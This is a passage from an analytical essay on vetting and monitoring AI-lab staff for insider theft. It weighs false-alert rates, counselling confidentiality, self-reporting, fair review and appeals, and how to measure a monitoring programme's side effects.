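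It is unclear whether a private SF-86 could lawfully copy the government's mental-health questions. American disability law generally forbids employers from asking about medical conditions before making a job offer, and afterwards limits such questions to those the job requires. Thiergart and colleagues' open questions include how to screen people who are not US citizens and whether monitoring is feasible under California's privacy laws. They also doubt that private vetting can be good enough without government help. The draft's personnel controls don't include an appeal, although a separate document covers how to judge each case.

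Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, but contributors do not necessarily endorse it, according to its acknowledgements. If all the leading labs adopted it, researchers could no longer escape this kind of vetting by moving to a rival.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the most intrusive measures. At their fourth level, staff with the most sensitive knowledge disclose any relationship that might expose them to pressure, and security staff combine records of those employees' travel, meetings, movements and messages. Employees also have their papers and social media posts reviewed, and may have their bags searched as they leave. At the fifth level, only people with a national clearance or an equivalent have access, remote work on sensitive research ends, and some staff might have to live on site.

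They say that their top two levels would change how a lab operates, and they do not recommend that every lab adopt them. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the costs would be high but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them. Of the 20 workshop participants, only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would bear most of these costs had little part in estimating them.

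Other proposals would involve the government more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a plan for a national programme to protect AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes clearance-like systems inside labs, run by officers who know how clearance decisions work. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists help with vetting staff as one form these partnerships could take.

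Continuous vetting would affect fewer people under Just Security's proposal, because it would apply only to the few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Most employees would go through only basic checks, and those who test dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about foreign contacts.

### Personnel files and psychological data

Some proposals would add personnel records to the technical data. The draft SL5 standard reproduces government guidance that calls human-resources records especially important, because "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues come before some insider crimes. The guidance also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers.

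At an AI lab, these warning signs could lead the security team to suspect the wrong people. A safety researcher who keeps objecting to a launch, argues with her manager and gets a poor review for it may have much the same file as an employee angry enough to steal. If the security team watches her more closely as a result, colleagues could conclude that disagreeing with management makes them suspects.

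Other suggestions include personality tests and psychological questionnaires. People in distress would have a reason to answer these dishonestly if security staff could see the results.

### Three real threats among 3,000 staff

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, of whom 3 intend to steal its secrets. Each year, its monitoring system detects 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 2% of innocent people. On average, it will raise 2.7 true alerts and about 60 false ones a year. As with the polygraph, most of the people it flags are innocent.

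| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 60 | 4% |
| 0.5% of innocent people flagged | 2.7 | 15 | 15% |
| 5% of innocent people flagged | 2.7 | 150 | 2% |
| Only half of real threats detected | 1.5 | 60 | 2% |
| 1 real threat | 0.9 | 60 | 1% |
| 30 real threats | 27 | 59 | 31% |

All of these rates are invented, and 90% detection is probably too high. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that operatives planted by a foreign state would remain hard to detect even at their fourth level of security.

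A vendor's "2%" could also be a monthly rate, which would be much worse than the meaning used here. If the system flagged 2% of innocent people every month, and each month's errors were independent, it would flag about 645 of them at least once in a year.

The false alerts might also be spread unevenly across staff. Suppose 1,000 of the staff have close ties to China, and each year the system wrongly flags 4% of them and 1% of everyone else. The total is still 60, but 40 of those alerts come from a third of the workforce. Over four years, an innocent employee in that group would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alert, compared with 4% for an innocent employee outside it.

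Monitoring that produces 60 false alerts a year could still be worth it to prevent theft. Suppose each false alert costs $50,000 in investigators' time and lost work, or $3 million a year in total. If an undetected thief has a 10% chance of succeeding that year, catching 2.7 thieves prevents 0.27 thefts on average. If each theft would cost $1 billion, that saves $270 million, or 90 times the cost of the false alerts.

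Monitoring's effect on everyone else could cost far more than the false alerts. If each employee produces $1 million of value a year and monitoring makes them all 1% less productive, the lab loses another $30 million. That brings the total cost to $33 million, and the system is still worth having if a theft would cost more than about $122 million.

Monitoring is worth less if other safeguards already stop most thefts. If limits on access and copying had cut a thief's chance of success from 10% to 1%, monitoring would prevent only $27 million of expected losses, less than it costs. It could still be worthwhile if the lab also counted harm to the public, since a stolen model might help someone carry out an attack. If each theft caused $10 billion of harm in total, monitoring would prevent $270 million of expected losses even with those safeguards.

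## Which ways of monitoring do the least harm?

The least harmful programme would probably reserve the most intrusive checks for the few people who could do the most damage. The employer would tell everyone what it collects, leave counselling unmonitored, and let people answer an accusation before they could lose their jobs over it. Each of these limits reduces security somewhat, though often by less than it seems. Researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, in workplaces with no secrets to protect.

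### Health questions and counselling

The 2016 clearance form asks about impaired judgment instead of treatment. Judging by the survey of doctors, this probably makes people slightly less reluctant to seek care. But the security office doesn't learn about some serious conditions, and people whose judgment has declined may notice this later than others do.

Colleagues can fill part of that gap. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) lists patterns of concern, such as paranoid, violent or bizarre behaviour, which people can notice without knowing anyone's diagnosis. Lang, the director of PERSEREC, still counts a few serious disorders as a concern if they aren't treated effectively. An AI lab could respond to worrying conduct without asking about diagnoses.

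Better questions will achieve little if staff think the security team can read a counsellor's notes. A lab could pay an outside provider to keep sessions confidential and report only how many people it saw. Before their first session, staff would see a short list of exceptions to confidentiality, such as a serious threat to someone's life. An exception for "any security concern" would be too broad, because an engineer with a foreign boyfriend would have to guess whether the relationship counted.

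Evidence from other groups suggests that this separation matters. Just over half of the French pilots surveyed said they would report symptoms if a procedure protected their careers, and service members disclosed fewer suicidal thoughts when their answers could lead to a referral. Neither finding shows how many more people would book an appointment.

The counsellor might learn that a foreign official has threatened a researcher's parents, and be unable to tell the lab. But the researcher would probably have kept quiet if she had expected the counsellor to pass this on. The counsellor can also encourage her to go to the security team herself, which she is more likely to do if the lab treats people well when they come forward.

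### Credit for coming forward

The sergeant with the late car loan has good reason to report it, because a credit check will probably find it anyway. No database would reveal the threat to the researcher's parents, so she might put the chance of discovery at 5%. If she thinks discovery would carry a 10% chance of losing her job, staying silent carries a 0.5% risk, and the lab would have to make reporting less risky than that. Employees should therefore get the most credit for reporting the problems that monitoring is least able to find.

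Lang recommends a reporting process that does not punish people and has visible outcomes, though he mainly discusses reports about colleagues. He also cites an experiment in which only 20% of those who had said they would report sexual harassment did so, even though reporting took a single click. A lab should therefore count the reports it receives rather than rely on what staff say they would do.

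Leniency toward staff who report their own problems could weaken deterrence, and a thief might admit to a small debt to appear honest. A lab can reduce both risks by offering leniency only to those who come forward before an alert, and by making clear that a confession does not excuse theft or sabotage.

### Explaining the monitoring and giving staff a say

In the pooled studies, staff who knew more about how their employer monitored them were more satisfied, but open employers may also be better in other ways. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) provides stronger evidence that explanations matter, although it is about a pay cut. An American manufacturer that had lost two large contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one plant, chosen at random, the company president held a 90-minute meeting in which he apologised, showed charts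 of the company's finances and spent about an hour answering questions. At the other, a vice-president spoke for about 15 minutes, did not apologise and offered to take only one or two questions.

| Plant | Stock unaccounted for during the pay cut | Resignations during the pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 |
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 |

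Compared with the plant that had no pay cut, losses were 5.2 percentage points higher after the brief explanation and 2.0 points higher after the full one. The extra theft was therefore about 60% lower with the full explanation. The three plants had similar losses before and after the pay cut, but only one plant received each explanation, so local differences could explain part of the result. The meeting with the full explanation also had a more senior speaker, more information and an apology, and it is unclear which of these helped. Missing tools are also a poor guide to the theft of trade secrets.

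Telling staff that monitoring is for their benefit may do little to reduce its harm. Siegel, the lead author of one of the meta-analyses, surveyed 365 industrial workers at 29 German organisations and, separately, 250 employees online for his doctoral thesis, *Electronic Monitoring of Employees* (2022). He expected monitoring to do less harm when staff thought it supported their development, but neither survey reliably showed this. In the first, monitoring was more negatively linked to satisfaction at organisations where staff thought it gave them more of this support. Each survey took place at a single point in time, so they cannot establish causes, but they are still a good reason not to present a security system as a benefit to staff.

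Siegel found some support for involving employees. Monitoring was less strongly linked to dissatisfaction among workers whose supervisors asked for their views, although the difference was small and did not extend to stress. German companies must involve works councils, which represent employees, when they introduce monitoring systems. But organisations with a council used about as many monitoring methods as those without one (5.9 compared with 5.6, out of a possible 15). This suggests that a council is unlikely to block all monitoring or to reduce it by itself.

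Some decisions about monitoring are safer to share with staff than others. Meta let staff pause monitoring for half an hour, which was acceptable in a programme that collected training data, but in a security system a thief could use the pause to copy a file. Staff could help decide how long the lab keeps records, who may read them and whether managers may use them for other purposes, with little loss of security.

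### Checking fewer people

In the earlier example, a lab has 3,000 employees, three of whom intend to steal its secrets. Suppose the lab limits intrusive monitoring to the 150 people who can copy model weights, and two of the three thieves are among them. If the system still detects 90% of thieves and flags 2% of innocent people a year, it will raise about 3 false alerts instead of 60, and 1.8 true ones instead of 2.7. More than a third of its alerts will be true, compared with 4% before. However, the intrusive monitoring will miss the third thief.

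Limiting checks to a few roles protects model weights much better than research ideas. Someone outside those roles who cannot copy the weights may be able to steal little else of comparable value, but hundreds of people may know an important research idea and can take it with them in their heads.

Spies may also be much rarer than one in a thousand. Lang counts more than 200 convicted spies among over 20 million people who have held US clearances since the Second World War, or about 1 in 100,000. He concludes that nobody can build a reliable predictive model for something so rare. At that rate, the lab's system would flag about 2,200 innocent people for every spy it caught. The true rate is higher because some spies are never convicted, and AI labs may attract more spies. But the rarer spies are, the stronger the case for concentrating monitoring on the people who could do the most damage.

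### Human review, replies and appeals

Software can detect unusual behaviour but not the reason for it. Lang points out that slurred speech can come from alcohol or low blood sugar, and that someone who opens files outside her job may be a thief or may just be keen to learn. Suppose reviewers correctly clear nine in ten of the lab's original 60 false alerts and wrongly clear one in ten of its 2.7 true ones. Investigators would then look into about 6 innocent people and 2.4 thieves a year, and the lab would miss one extra thief about every four years.

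Real reviewers may do worse, especially if they assume that the software is right. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a Carnegie Mellon article, recommends that investigators look for evidence against their suspicions as well as for them. Lang wants the review team to include specialists in human resources, security and clinical psychology. He also wants it to clear innocent people quickly, before colleagues who can see the data start to treat them as suspects. However, his team could order psychological evaluations and combine vetting, performance and personnel records. Staff would need to know that the team's psychologist does not also treat employees.

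*Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from INSA, a membership body for the US intelligence industry, likewise says that AI alerts should support human decisions, not replace them. But it also describes using AI to look for disengagement and anger in employees' messages. Human review offers less protection here, because an employee may really be angry for reasons that have nothing to do with stealing. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Paul Martin says that some published lists of warning signs seem to rest on "little more than guesswork".

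Reviewers may also make factual errors that the employee could easily correct, and DOHA found errors in some formal clearance notices. A lab could give a suspected employee the main facts in writing, listen to her answer, and have someone outside the security team decide any appeal.

*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, offers modest evidence that fair procedures also matter for security. Employees' views on whether procedures were fair helped explain how much theft they had observed, while job satisfaction and views on fair pay did not. But the theft could have come first and led managers to treat everyone more harshly.

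An appeal takes time and reveals some of what investigators know. The lab can suspend the employee's access while it hears her case and keep her on full pay. It does not have to explain how its software detected the activity, but she needs to know what the lab thinks she did to give a useful answer.

### Do supportive employers have fewer insider incidents?

Lang argues that security and support should go together because most spies did not intend to spy when they joined the government. This appears to be true of all but one of the more than 200 Americans convicted of spying. They later developed money problems, grievances or divided loyalties, and help at that point might have changed what they did. But it is impossible to say how many it would have stopped, because many loyal employees have the same problems. The figures also exclude spies who were never caught, some of whom may have joined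 in order to spy.

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2016) tried to measure whether support reduces misconduct. They first examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders had done serious harm. All three thought their employer was unsupportive and two were disengaged from their work, but only one was on bad terms with colleagues. The researchers then asked specialists at 23 organisations to rate how well supported staff felt and how often staff stole data or sabotaged systems. Each extra point for support on a five-point scale was associated with a misconduct rating about one point lower, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 2.7.

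This does not show that support prevents misconduct. One person at each organisation gave both ratings, so specialists who thought well of their employer may have rated it favourably on everything. The survey covered only 23 of the roughly 90 organisations in the group, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), and most of the specialists left some questions blank. An employer might also become less supportive after discovering a theft. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise from the survey or establish the cause.

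They also built a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 staff, in which better morale cut the number of incidents over 20 years from six to three. The model assumes that a fixed share of disgruntled employees will attack, so this result is not independent evidence.

Greenberg's pay-cut study comes closest to a causal test, because the company treated staff differently at the two plants and theft differed too. A similar test for serious insider incidents would be impractical. At the simulation's rate of 0.3 incidents a year per 1,000 staff, researchers would need about 157,000 employee-years in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. A lab that split its 3,000 staff evenly into two groups would take more than a century to collect that much data.

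Other experiments suggest that treating staff well does not always prevent theft. Ohio State University's *Nearly any employee may be willing to steal from their companies* describes Greenberg's later study of 270 customer-service staff, in which an ethics programme mainly restrained people already inclined to be honest. *Can rewards induce corresponding forms of theft?* reports experiments in which people who received a reward became more likely to steal the same kind of thing they had been given. In a related survey, this link was weaker among people who thought their employer's procedures were fair.

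Supporting staff does not weaken security as long as the lab keeps its other safeguards. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends combining support with those safeguards, for example by giving monitored staff more control over their work and offering a confidential grievance procedure alongside penalties for breaking rules.

### Does openness help wrongdoers?

If a lab tells staff what it monitors, it also tells any thieves among them, who can exploit any exemption. Lang reports that some convicted spies saw the predictable five-year gap between reviews as an opportunity, and that some of them stepped up their spying and planned to leave before the next review. INSA warns that sophisticated insiders may also disguise their activity.

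A lab can limit this risk by telling staff only what they need to know: what kinds of records it collects, why, who sees them and how long it keeps them. It can keep secret how many downloads will trigger an alert, because that would be far more useful to a thief than to staff.

Openness about monitoring can also deter misconduct. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, a survey of 269 computer users at eight companies, linked awareness of monitoring with weaker intentions to misuse systems. Siegel's online survey suggests that monitoring affects misconduct in two opposite ways. Employees under more monitoring thought they were more likely to be caught, and this belief was associated with less misconduct. They were also slightly more likely to feel that their employer had broken its promises, and this feeling was associated with more misconduct.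 Both effects were tiny, and they roughly cancelled each other out. The misconduct in his survey included playing mean pranks, so it is weak evidence of how a professional spy would react.

Keeping the software's methods secret also provides limited protection. In a PERSEREC study that Lang cites, 73% of insiders who removed sensitive material did so without technology, most often by hiding it in a bag or their clothing. Colleagues may notice behavior that software cannot detect, but they need a reporting channel they trust.

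Suppose the software catches half of all thieves and colleagues independently report 40%. Together they catch 70%. Now suppose openness about the monitoring cuts the software's figure to 45%. If it also makes colleagues more willing to speak up, and they report 50%, the total rises to 72.5%. If they still report 40%, the total falls to 67%. Openness may therefore improve security or weaken it, depending on how colleagues respond.

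An employer can exempt counselling records from monitoring with little risk, because they rarely contain evidence of theft. Exempting senior executives is much riskier because it would leave some of the people with the widest access unchecked.

### What a lab could measure

A lab should start collecting data before it announces a new programme, since people may change their behaviour as soon as they hear about it. It should also ask staff directly. In surveys cited by Lang, more than 70% of employers thought they supported their staff's mental health adequately, but only 27% of employees agreed.

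| Measure | How to collect it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling use | The outside provider reports total first visits twice a year | A stressful product launch |
| Self-reports | The security team counts those that arrive before an alert | Clearer reporting rules |
| Departures | Human resources compares monitored and unmonitored roles | A rival's hiring drive |
| Internal dissent | An outside firm asks whether staff would challenge a decision | A controversial decision |
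| False alarms | The security team counts alerts about people who did nothing wrong, and the days taken to clear them | More sensitive software |

A fall in some of these figures could be good or bad news. If fewer people use counselling, they may be coping better, but the lab should also run an anonymous survey about stress to check. Fewer objections may mean that staff agree with management or that they are afraid to disagree.

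Totals can also identify people in small groups. If one person leaves a team of 40 and the provider's monthly count of clients from that team falls from 14 to 13, colleagues may guess that the person who left was a client. The provider should report only on large groups and round its figures. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends looking closely at small pockets of negative survey answers, because a single bad manager can increase risk. That advice is sensible, but in a team of six it could expose whoever complained.

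For the most sensitive questions, a lab could use randomised response. For example, each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether fear of monitoring has kept them from seeking counselling. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the lab can still estimate the share of employees who have been kept from seeking counselling. If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

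A single lab could detect only fairly large changes. If 180 of its 3,000 employees normally make a first counselling visit each year, a fall of less than about 36 would be hard to distinguish from chance. If a lab normally loses 450 people a year, a rise of less than about 55 would be equally hard to detect, so it could miss the roughly 42 extra departures implied by the earlier rough estimate. Several labs could detect smaller effects by pooling their totals, particularly if each introduced the programme in some teams a year before the rest.
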